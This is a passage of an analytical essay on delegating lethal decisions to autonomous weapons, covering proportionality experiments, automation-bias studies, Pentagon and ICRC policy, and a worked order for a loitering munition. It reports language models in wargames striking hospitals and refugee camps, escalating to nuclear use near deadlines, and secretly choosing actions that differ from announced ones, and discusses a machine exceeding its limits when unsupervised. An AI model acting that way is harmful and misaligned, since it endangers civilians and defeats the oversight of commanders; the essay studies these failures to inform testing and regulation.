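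The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators had been trained to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software had misclassified an aircraft as a missile only once in every 10,000 sorties, it would have shown operators about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. Nearly a third of the apparent missiles would then have been friendly aircraft.

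## Testing the judgement of people and of machines

After the *Vincennes* and Patriot disasters, investigators could establish what each aircraft had been. An armed force testing judgement before delegating a decision often has no such fact to check against. It can put a launcher on a test range and count how often a munition finds it, but it has no correct answer to check when the question is how many civilian deaths destroying that launcher would justify.

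### What to test when there is no agreed answer

A test can still reveal bad judgement without settling which decision was best.

| Check | A test using the launcher | A bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Present the same case twice, with the options in a different order | The decision changes |
| Sensitivity to relevant facts | Raise the number of shoppers from 1 to 20, or cancel Thursday's flight | The willingness to attack stays the same |
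| Respect for clear limits | Offer a strike on the market itself, or a bomb where a smaller munition would work equally well | The decision-maker chooses either of them |
| Agreement with experts | Put the same cases to experienced officers | The answers fall far outside the officers' range |

Only the last check depends on what other people would decide. An officer should become less willing to attack as the market fills up, whether they would accept two deaths or ten.

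Testers have to decide beforehand which facts ought to matter, which can be hard. Roblyer (2009) designed two experiments, with military officers and defence civilians, around the idea that people weigh the same target and the same civilian risk differently depending on whether their side is winning. Such a difference could be a bias, but it could also be good judgement, because destroying a launcher may be worth more to a side that is about to lose its last air route.

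A program can agree with experts often without judging well. Suppose that for each of 100 proposed strikes, 70 per cent of officers would approve. Two officers picked at random would give the same answer 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A program that approved every strike without examining it would agree with a random officer 70 per cent of the time, more often than the officers agree with each other. Testers could detect such a program by varying the number of shoppers near the target, because it would approve the strike however many there were.

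The experts who grade a test may have biases too. Anyone who applies the Rendulic rule has to ignore hindsight. Broude and Levy (2019), in *Outcome Bias and Expertise*, set up an experiment on whether knowing the outcome sways lay people, legal experts and people with field experience. Testers can avoid this bias by not telling the graders how an attack turned out.

### How far experts disagree

*Unreliable protection* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, 2020) reports the main experiment on proportionality. The participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who specialise in the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. An earlier report in Hebrew, *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019), gives detailed figures.

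Each participant read about two wartime attacks, one on an enemy's main headquarters and the other on a fairly small air base. Those who considered the target legitimate then said how many civilian deaths they would accept. They could answer none, a specific number or almost any number, or say they had no reasoned answer. To test for bias, the researchers varied the order of the attacks and whether each was set in the past or the future. For some participants, the question also mentioned 30 deaths.

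The academics and officers clearly understood the rule. They mostly avoided the two extreme answers, while the public split fairly evenly between those answers and a specific number. But the experts who gave a number disagreed widely about what it should be.

| Group | Headquarters: median (middle half of answers) | Air base: median (middle half of answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 (50 to 500) | 50 (15 to 100) |
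| Officers | 50 (30 to 200) | 50 (20 to 100) |
| American public | 47.5 (10 to 100) | 40 (12 to 100) |

About a quarter of these academics would accept no more than 50 deaths to destroy the headquarters, and about a quarter would accept 500 or more. Academic discipline did not explain the spread, and neither did combat experience among the officers. Nationality explained some of it. Israeli officers accepted fewer deaths than American officers, and the Americans disagreed more among themselves. For the headquarters, the middle half of the American officers' answers spanned a range 5.43 times their median. Even among the academics from outside the United States, who agreed most, that range was 1.15 times the median.

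The experts did better on sensitivity. On average, individual academics and officers allowed more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, although the officers' two medians were the same. The public did not make this distinction reliably. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, a separate experiment with 331 legal experts, also found that judgements about targeted killings responded to relevant facts. Statman and colleagues found that mentioning 30 deaths influenced the academics and the public, but they found no such effect among the officers.

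In a reply printed with the Hebrew report, the lawyer Mordechai Kremnitzer attributes part of the disagreement to different estimates of the military advantage. That seems plausible, because the participants had only a short description and no campaign plan. A commander's staff could bring the estimates closer together by explaining what the headquarters does and how soon the enemy could replace it. Better information would not settle how many lives that advantage is worth. Sulitzeanu-Kenan says in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, "Nobody can actually say what this number should be".

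The experiment has a more important limit for questions of military necessity, because participants were always told that there was no less harmful way to gain the same advantage. The results therefore don't show whether officers would have noticed that jamming was enough, or that a strike could wait until the market closed. Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan call for research on this point, since they think the duty to avoid unnecessary harm can protect civilians when experts cannot agree on proportionality.

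Such research would be easier to score than research on proportionality, because some choices are wrong whatever value a person gives the target. An example is using a bomb when a smaller munition would work equally well. A tester could include a few such cases among harder ones and count the mistakes.

In another reply, the lawyer Amichai Cohen argues that the proportionality rule was never meant to produce a number. In Cohen's view, it protects civilians mainly by making commanders gather intelligence, plan carefully, give warnings and investigate afterwards. A test based on this view would record what the decision-maker did before answering. An officer or program that requested a new image of the market would do better than one that relied on yesterday's, even if both approved the strike.

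*In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical article about the experiment, takes the disagreement as a reason to approach the rule through virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that starts from good character. That approach would make a machine much harder to test, because correct answers would not show that it had any character.

### People who take advice from a machine

The officers in that experiment decided alone. An officer who uses a decision-support system can also make mistakes by trusting it too much, which psychologists call automation bias, or too little, which they call algorithm aversion.

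In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, responded to advice when identifying aircraft. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether its advice would be correct.

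People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and 16 per cent among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little about a subject. However, changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong, so these rates measure how readily people follow advice, not how often it misleads them.

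In a later study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had also attended university and were no older than 25. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the comparison group 9.0 per cent. In only the rounds where the AI was wrong, and after adjusting for skill at the task and background in AI, the rates were about 8 and 18 per cent.

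The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as thoroughly tested as for one described as still in testing, whereas the description made almost no difference to the public. Both kinds of adviser were right equally often in the experiment, so the description did not indicate whose advice was more accurate, although relying on it would be sensible if it were true.

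Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice 44.4 per cent of the time and the public 45.1 per cent. These figures probably exaggerate how much people distrusted the AI. The cadets received AI advice in 516 of the easier rounds, and it should have been correct in about 258. Kahn and colleagues count 229 rejections. If these were all real rejections, the cadets must nearly always have started with the wrong answer. But they had got 77 per cent right in practice, so the count seems to include cadets who were already right and kept their answer.

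The lower error rate among cadets is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that military training reduces errors. The two surveys were three years apart, and the cadets differed from the public in other ways, such as being American and knowing more about AI. The task was to recognise an aircraft, so the results are weak evidence of whether an officer would notice a good reason to spare a launcher.

Conditions in a real headquarters could produce more automation bias than the experiment did. Participants had to give their own answer before they saw the advice, while an officer reviewing a list of proposed targets sees the software's answer first. The advice in the experiment was also right only about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that people make more automation bias errors when a tool is consistently accurate, so officers may find it harder to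 catch the mistakes that a good tool still makes.

### Language models in simulated wars

Researchers have also tested the judgement of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated air wars with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation, six copies of one model each led an invented country for 14 turns. The wars were set in Eastern Europe, the Middle East or the South China Sea, with ten simulations per model in each region.

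On every turn, each country could choose up to three actions from a list of 30. Fifteen were strikes, with five on military targets such as an airbase, five on targets with both civilian and military uses, such as a bridge, and five on plainly civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Average civilian strikes per simulation |
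|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 |

Each simulation allowed up to 252 actions (6 × 14 × 3), so even LLaMA-3.1 used less than 2 per cent of them to strike civilian targets. That is still far too often to choose an option such as bombing a refugee camp. The averages are uncertain because there were only 30 simulations per model. For GPT-4o, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.41 to 2.59 civilian strikes. The difference in average strikes between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 is statistically reliable, but GPT-4o's average is not clearly different from either. The region made no clear difference to how often the models struck civilian targets.

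Results varied widely between runs of the same model. Gemini-2.5 chose no civilian target in about 25 of its 30 simulations, so its 27 civilian strikes all came from the other five, averaging more than five each. The other two models' civilian strikes were similarly clustered. Perhaps one country's attack provoked others, or choosing one such strike made a model more likely to justify another.

This clustering makes a short test misleading. If one simulation in six contains a civilian strike, a tester who runs ten simulations has about a 16 per cent chance of seeing none, since (5/6)¹⁰ is about 0.16. The tester would need 17 simulations to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. For a fault that appears in one simulation in 1,000, the same chance would require about 3,000 simulations.

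The wars also became more harmful as they went on. Drinkall used three real attacks to estimate the deaths from each kind of civilian or dual-use strike. The average estimate rose from 16.5 deaths per strike in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. These estimates are useful for comparing models, but they would poorly predict deaths in a real war because they don't account for the time of day or how many people live nearby.

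The experiment shows that a model may choose an obviously unlawful action when it is listed as an option. This is worrying for software that drafts war plans, but matters less for a loitering munition that can strike only vehicles matching a target profile. Such a weapon cannot target a hospital, though it can hit a launcher parked outside one. Drinkall acknowledges that the long list of strikes may also have encouraged violence. No human players took part for comparison.

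*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. The scenarios included human shields, protected cultural sites and military objectives beside protected buildings. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92.0 per cent of the decisions where a legal limit applied, and GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5 per cent. Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on modest hardware, complied in 31.0 per cent.

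The low score may be more relevant to weapons than the high ones, because a munition that has lost its radio link cannot reach a large model in a data centre and can use only the computer it carries. Li and colleagues also found that performance fell sharply when they compressed models to save memory or removed part of the intelligence from a scenario. Models broke the law less often when they had to set out their reasoning before answering, but a munition in its final dive does not have time for that.

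Military law experts supplied the legal judgements behind the scores. This method is sound for judging an attack on a hospital that nobody is using for military purposes, but much weaker for judging proportionality, because a different panel of experts might have marked some of the same answers differently. A single score for both kinds of case could obscure the fact that a model is excellent at one and poor at the other.

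The benchmark also scores models on choosing targets, allocating resources and timing, which are close to the decisions of whether, how and when to attack. But a high score for tactics would not show that a model had looked for a less harmful way to achieve the same result. A better test would include a jammer that worked as well as a bomb and record whether the model used it.

### Nuclear crises and deadlines

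Kenneth Payne, a researcher at King's College London, studied decisions on a much larger scale in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, the models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

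No model chose to give in or withdraw, even under severe pressure, although the models sometimes reduced the violence. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare but did happen.

Deadlines greatly changed the results. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 went from winning none to winning 75 per cent. Payne describes one model as apparently passive in open-ended crises but willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at a deadline. Tests that used only open-ended games would not have revealed this willingness.

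The attack on the launcher has a deadline too, since the transport aircraft fly on Thursday night. Testers could give a system the same case with the flight two hours away and then two days away. Its answers could reasonably differ, because an attacker with two days has time to wait for the market to close. The system would fail the test if it began to accept strikes on the market itself as the deadline approached.

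Each pair of different models met only six times, so the exact winning rates mean little. The games also rewarded winning a contest between two states, and a model may treat a fictional war differently from a real one. So the games give no estimate of how often a weapon would attack unnecessarily, but they show that testing a model in one setting is not enough to predict its behaviour in another.

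Two wargame studies from 2024, which Payne reviews, had already raised similar concerns. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts, and Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than human experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. The models in those studies are now several generations old, and companies have released newer models than those in the 2026 studies. The results describe the versions tested, so each new version needs a new test.

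### DARPA's ASIMOV programme

In 2024 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme called ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) to develop tests for autonomous military systems in general. The programme aims to measure how ethically difficult a planned use of autonomy is and how ready a system is to handle that difficulty. It does not build weapons. The contractors include Lockheed Martin, RTX and the University of New South Wales.

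Measuring difficulty separately is a good idea because a success rate means little unless we know how hard the tests were. A munition that made the right choice in 99 per cent of tests in empty desert might do so in only 70 per cent beside a market. If testers reported one average, it could hide the higher failure rate beside the market.

Somebody still has to decide which cases are difficult. Testers could measure this by how much experts disagree. If 95 out of 100 officers would make the same decision, the case is easy and a system that decides otherwise has probably made a mistake. If the officers split evenly, neither answer should count as an error, but the case may be a good one to leave to a person. This method would work badly if the officers shared a bias, so testers would need officers from more than one country or service.

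### As good as which commander?

Supporters of autonomous weapons often say that a machine need only do as well as a person. Testers can apply that standard to facts and forecasts. They can check a machine's count of the people in the market and a trained analyst's count against the true number. Given enough cases, they can also compare forecasts of when launchers will leave. For a fair comparison, the machine and the analyst must have the same pictures and the same amount of time, and the analyst must have the usual help from staff.

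The standard works much less well for valuations. In the experiment by Statman and colleagues, a machine that accepted 60 deaths for the headquarters and one that accepted 490 would both have fallen within the middle half of the academics' answers. Both would be "as good as a human expert", although the second would allow about eight times as many deaths.

The median answer would give testers a single number, but there is no reason to think it is the right one. The median would also depend on whom the testers asked, since American and Israeli officers gave different answers. A government that adopted it would be making a political choice about civilian deaths and presenting it as a technical measurement.

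It would be more honest for the commander to state the valuation and for testers to check whether the machine follows it. For the choice between the bomb, the small munition and jamming, a tester could set the target weight V at 12 and vary the crowd and the chances of success in 1,000 cases. Each case would have a correct answer under the commander's stated values, so the tester could count how often the machine chose differently.

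That test measures obedience to a valuation, not whether the valuation is wise, so the commander must remain responsible for V. It also cannot cover reasons nobody thought to include, such as the crew's rescue work at the collapsed building.

Where legal limits are clear, a machine should be held to an absolute standard. If it violated them in 8 per cent of its decisions, or about one in twelve, and some of those violations were as plain as an attack on a refugee camp, a rate of 7 or 9 per cent among tired officers would do little to justify using it. An armed force would remove an officer who knowingly chose such a target, so it has no reason to accept a machine that selects one just because the machine's average violation rate is respectable.

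### One repeated error or many scattered ones

Even if a person and a machine make mistakes equally often, the mistakes may be distributed differently. Suppose an air force launches 100 munitions every night, and each has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking a market lorry for a launcher. If the errors are independent, there will be about five wrong strikes a night and almost never more than 15. If all the munitions share one fault that appears in certain weather, the average may still be five a night, but with no wrong strikes on 19 nights out of 20 and 100 on the other.

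The shared fault is usually worse in war. A hundred wrong strikes in one night could empty a town or bring another country into the conflict before anyone understood what had happened. A shared fault is also much easier to exploit than scattered errors, because an enemy who discovered it could trigger it deliberately, for example by parking lorries of the right shape beside a school.

But a shared fault is easier to correct once found, because a single update can fix every munition. An air force that launched five munitions a night and checked the results each morning would probably discover the fault after five wrong strikes or fewer. If it launched all 100 together, it would discover the fault too late to correct any of them. The danger of repeated error therefore depends partly on how quickly a force uses the weapon and whether it checks the results.

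Human errors can follow a pattern too. Danielson (2024) reports five studies suggesting that people tend to assume unknown bystanders in a combat zone are enemies. If most officers share that assumption, their mistakes will repeatedly harm the same kind of victim, and asking a second officer will not help much. Officers can also share a mistake because they trained at the same school or read the same faulty intelligence report.

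Having different people review a strike provides some protection when their errors are independent. If two officers each miss 10 per cent of the strikes that ought to be stopped, and for unrelated reasons, only 1 per cent will get past both. Running the same program twice may give no such benefit, because a fault that causes an error once will probably cause it again. Two officers who both start from that program's recommendation are also less independent than they appear. The aircraft experiments suggest having at least one officer record a decision before seeing the recommendation.

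## Setting the limits of a delegation

An armed force can use tests to find the situations where a weapon goes wrong, then limit the delegation to exclude them. Limits for a loitering munition have to be more exact than a briefing for a sergeant, because the munition will apply its instructions as written.

### Writing the order

The officer sets the purpose first because most of the other limits follow from it. For example, the purpose "keep the launcher from firing at tonight's flight" expires once the aircraft have passed, whereas "destroy the launcher" has no natural end. The officer then chooses which of the three decisions to hand over. If the munition may choose when to attack, the method must be acceptable at every moment in its window. The officer can fix the remaining limits only after these steps. Each of these limits prevents a particular error but has a drawback.

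| Limit | Error it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A strike that no longer helps the operation | Anyone who captures the order learns the plan |
| Decisions handed over | The weapon settles a question nobody tested it on | Staff must find time for the rest |
| Target type | A strike on something that merely resembles the target | The weapon may ignore a launcher under a tarpaulin |
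| Area | A strike in surroundings the officer never considered | At 40 kilometres an hour, a launcher can drive three kilometres and escape in four and a half minutes |
| Duration | A strike based on an old assessment | The target may appear too late |
| Number of strikes | One fault repeats itself many times | The target survives if the only strike misses |
| Permitted methods | Needless harm from a heavier weapon or a bad angle | Often a lower chance of success |
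| Conditions for holding fire | A strike on a scene the officer would not have approved | The enemy can stage those conditions |
| Named supervisor | Everyone assumes that somebody else is watching | One officer's full attention |
| Way to stop | A strike that somebody already knows is wrong | A radio link that the enemy can detect and jam |
| Records | The same mistake next week | Storage, and evidence that may embarrass the force |

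Adding a hold-fire condition after every mistake can block many good attacks. If each of six conditions wrongly blocks 10 per cent of good attacks, independently of the others, only about 53 per cent (0.9⁶) will go ahead. A commander who urgently needs the launcher destroyed might then give up on the munition and send a bomb, which has no hold-fire conditions.

The supervisor also needs a manageable workload. If each alert takes 40 seconds to understand and answer, and ten munitions each raise one every five minutes, the supervisor has 400 seconds of work every 300 seconds. The supervisor could just about handle seven munitions while doing nothing else.

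A delegation's stop mechanism consists of an order that a person can send and a default action for when no order can get through. Records should cover the attacks the munition withheld as well as those it carried out. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a condition is saving lives or only blocking good attacks.

### A delegation for the launcher

It is now a quarter to two on Thursday. The major in charge has decided to attack the launcher with the small munition once the market has closed, and will let the munition choose the exact moment. The munition will take off at two and can circle for two hours. The order might read as follows.

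1. Keep the launcher from firing at the transport aircraft that pass the town at ten tonight. If headquarters cancels the flight, this order lapses.
2. The major has decided to attack this launcher with a small munition. The munition decides when.
3. Strike only the vehicle that the major marked on the drone's picture at 1.40 pm. If the munition loses sight of it for more than ten seconds, a person must mark it again.
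4. Stay over the market square and the first three kilometres of the east road. Do not strike within 200 metres of the school.
5. Strike between 2.15 and 3.45 pm.
6. Strike once.
7. Approach from the east and aim at the side of the vehicle farthest from the stalls.
8. Hold fire while the camera shows more than three people within 40 metres of the vehicle, or an ambulance within 100 metres.
9. Captain Brandt watches the picture for the whole flight and has no other duties.
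10. Captain Brandt can order the munition to break off until five seconds before impact. If the link fails for more than a minute, the munition flies to the empty quarry and disarms itself.
11. Save the pictures, the counts of people, every hold and every order.

Line 5 gives the stallholders a quarter of an hour to leave and keeps enough fuel in reserve to reach the quarry.

The Pentagon would class this munition as semi-autonomous because a person chose the launcher, and it probably falls outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon too. Rules written only for autonomous weapons would therefore not cover this order, even though no person chooses when the munition kills. Those rules would apply if the major sent the munition to search the northern hills for any launcher it could find, since that would delegate part of the decision about whether to attack.

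### Two ways the order could fail

At 2.40, eight stallholders are eating lunch under a canvas awning beside the launcher. The camera shows only two of them, so line 8 allows the munition to strike. Captain Brandt, who is looking at the same picture, sees no reason to object. The order's two apparent safeguards against this mistake both depend on that one camera.

The major could have posted an observer with a view under the awnings, or set the munition to hold fire whenever something blocked its view. In a square full of awnings, the second remedy might have kept it from ever striking.

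The order can also fail when the munition follows it exactly. At 2.30 the enemy jams every radio frequency around the town, which it can do without knowing about line 10. After a minute the munition turns back to the quarry, and so does the next one. At ten o'clock the launcher shoots down a transport aircraft.

Whether to keep line 10, which makes the munition turn back if it loses its link, depends on the major's other options. Suppose the target has a weight V of 10 and the munition has a 0.7 chance of success. Carrying on without the link then scores 7 − D, where D is the number of civilian deaths expected with nobody watching. If the major has no other option, turning back scores better only when D is above 7. If the major can jam the launcher instead, with a 0.6 chance of success and no expected deaths, that scores 6, so turning back is better when D is above 1, ignoring the price of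 the munition. A commander who wants a strict rule for lost links should therefore have the jammer ready before the munition takes off.

### The Pentagon's directive

The Pentagon issued its directive on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026) and revised it in January 2023. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered another update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September, so the 2023 text may no longer be in force.

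Michael Horowitz, then at the Pentagon, told Breaking Defense that the 2023 version of DoD Directive 3000.09 "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The directive requires two levels of review for programmes that move beyond laboratory work and field experiments. According to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, it also requires testing and a way for people to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways.

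The best-known requirement of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is that they must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) notes that the phrase has no formal definition. The United States explained in 2016 that it was deliberately vague, because the right level depends on the weapon and its surroundings. That is a fair reason not to set a single level in a policy that covers both ship defence and strikes beside markets. However, the vagueness also means that the protection of civilians in those markets depends on the order for each mission.

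The directive's distinction between weapon types can also become unclear after launch. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that a person has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. A Just Security article gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive does not make clear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one. If it does and the attacks are unlawful, it is uncertain whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible.

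Line 3 of the launcher's order deals with this problem by requiring a person to mark the vehicle again. With a similar line in the swarm's order, the drones would often return without attacking, because tanks under threat usually scatter.

Some limits exist only in procedure. The American company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each engagement. A force could remove that limit by changing its orders, without re-engineering the drone.

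Congress may write a limit into law. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep authority over lethal force with people. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is preparing to use autonomous weapons on a larger scale. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes an early December memo intended to get it established.

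### The ICRC's proposed treaty

The ICRC wants states to agree to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose users cannot understand, predict and explain what the weapons will do. It proposes limits on all other autonomous weapons, and several of these limits correspond to lines in the major's order.

| Limit | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | ICRC proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Bans no type | Only objects that are military by nature, and never people |
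| Area and duration | Left to commanders' intentions | Limits required, but no figures |
| Number of strikes | No set limit | Limit required, but no figure |
| Civilians nearby | The ordinary law of war applies | No civilians or civilian objects may be present |
| Stopping | People must be able to intervene if the weapon misbehaves | Supervision and shut-off as far as feasible, otherwise self-destruction or self-neutralisation |

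A search for launchers in empty hills could satisfy every item in the last column, but a search of the town could not, because of the market. An enemy could therefore protect its launchers from autonomous weapons by parking them near civilians, though the attacker could still use weapons for which a person picks the target. This drawback seems acceptable, since the attacker would need to look at the square before striking anyway.

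The ban on unpredictable weapons is harder to assess. The ICRC gives weapons that use machine learning as a likely example. Nearly all modern image recognition relies on machine learning, so a broad reading would ban most new loitering munitions, including some that perform very well in tests. A narrower reading would ban only weapons that keep learning after launch, or that nobody has tested in the conditions where they will be used. Choosing between these readings would be one of the negotiators' most important decisions.

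Treaties can set such limits in numbers. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts certain weapons from its ban if they contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each of which finds and strikes a single object and can destroy or deactivate itself. Numerical limits are easy to check, but a single number would not suit all autonomous weapons. A time limit of one hour might be too long for a weapon over a town and too short for a mine on the ocean floor to be useful.

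The ICRC also wants a backup for when no person can intervene, which would shut a weapon down once it "no longer serves the military purpose" for which it was launched. In practice this probably means a timer, since the munition cannot detect that a flight has been cancelled.

### What Geneva decided in November 2026

Sari says the June 2026 draft from the Geneva talks would not cover the major's order for the launcher, because a person chose the target.

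States then had to decide what to do with the draft. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Its Seventh Review Conference met in November, and many governments hoped it would open formal treaty negotiations.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording changed. Løvold clearly sides with the treaty's supporters, but readers can still see from the sequence what each change removed. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. By Thursday evening, the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed text, and "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".

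On Friday afternoon, a new version contained the term "framework protocol", which hardly anyone seemed to understand. At about two on Saturday morning, the text included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three they were gone, and the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

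The legal news service Jurist reports that a group of government experts will do this work in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only at the end whether the result is a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons, and raised procedural objections. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to one.

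Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Both reactions are understandable, because the experts can still draft strict limits under a mandate to "elaborate", but in 2028 a single government will be able to stop those limits from becoming law.

Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules must negotiate them outside this convention. States negotiated the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions that way, but the United States and Russia have joined neither. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated the same way could bind most governments but leave out some of the armed forces most likely to use the weapons.

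### Advance control directives

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes that commanders write an "advance control directive" setting out what an autonomous weapon may do while nobody can intervene, either because it acts too fast or because it waits too long for anyone to keep paying attention. These directives would resemble the ones many patients write while they are well, stating which treatments doctors may give them once they can no longer decide.

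Preparing the directive matters as much as the directive itself. Commanders would rehearse with lawyers, engineers and experienced officers in a simulation that slows down fast systems and speeds up slow ones, so that people can think through each decision at a human pace. The directive would then describe the weapon, the conditions it can work in, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and appetite for risk, who is responsible for which functions, and the records the weapon must keep. Devitt leaves each state to set the actual limits.

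A patient's directive loses force if doctors withheld important facts, and Devitt applies the same principle to a commander's signature. If the munition's makers knew that its camera could not see people under canvas and did not tell the major, the major did not agree to that risk by signing.

But Devitt cites a 2020 review that found extensive evidence that advance care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because illness develops in ways that nobody discussed. Devitt answers that designers can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that it cannot change its mind about the agreement. The first point is a good one, but the second helps little. Directives fail in hospitals because they did not foresee the circumstances, and a weapon that cannot depart from its instructions is less able to deal with unforeseen circumstances.

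Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) use Devitt's phrase differently in *Meaningful Human Command*. They start from mission command, the practice in many Western armies of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaving them to work out how. A commander would give a machine an aim and limits, and the machine would determine how to achieve the aim within those limits. They argue that constant human control wastes the advantages of autonomy and gives the enemy a radio link to attack.

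They illustrate this with a fictional robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to report with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, but the request does not get through, so it takes the detour. The commander approves when the request arrives later.

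This is sensible for an ambulance, and a good driver would do the same, but a weapon that reasoned this way would be dangerous. The munition over the market might detect four people near the launcher when the limit was three, fail to reach Captain Brandt, and strike because the major's overall aim was to protect the flight. It would then be exceeding its limits when nobody could check it. Hepworth and colleagues do want firm legal and ethical constraints on such machines. An order based on their approach would have to specify which limits the machine may exceed to achieve the aim and which it may never exceed. A weapon should never be allowed to exceed the limits that protect civilians.

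### Who answers for a bad strike

If the munition kills the eight people under the awning, the attacker's state is responsible under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, which covers all acts by members of its armed forces. This holds however the decision was delegated, but the delegation affects which individuals are accountable.

The American directive requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon to do so with appropriate care and to follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). That would cover both the major and Captain Brandt. The ICRC holds the people who planned and decided on the attack accountable for judging its lawfulness, which points mainly to the major, but its position paper sets aside the problems of proving fault.

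An advance control directive would make responsibility clearer on paper. The commander who signed it would answer for what it authorised, and the manufacturer would answer for the functions it designed. Devitt suggests that the higher commander should also understand the directive and accept ultimate responsibility. Hepworth and colleagues also keep responsibility with people, but they locate accountability "at the gestalt level of a military unit", in the unit as a whole. This reflects how armies work, since many people helped to put the munition over the market. However, an inquiry could then find that the unit failed without any individual having to explain line 8.

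Criminal liability is narrower. Article 85 of the Protocol makes it a grave breach to launch an indiscriminate attack knowing that it will cause excessive civilian harm. A major who never thought about awnings did not know that. The force can discipline or retrain a careless major, but a war crimes conviction would be unlikely. The same gap between carelessness and criminal liability exists when an officer carelessly drops a bomb, but autonomy may widen it because more of the mistakes will come from people who were far away and paying attention to something else.

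Naming a supervisor can also produce a scapegoat. Devitt describes soldiers who take the blame for a system they no longer really understood or had the power to influence. If Captain Brandt had only three seconds to notice a foot sticking out from under the canvas, naming the captain in line 9 would mostly protect the people who designed the arrangement. A supervisor should answer only for what a competent person could have seen and stopped in the time available.

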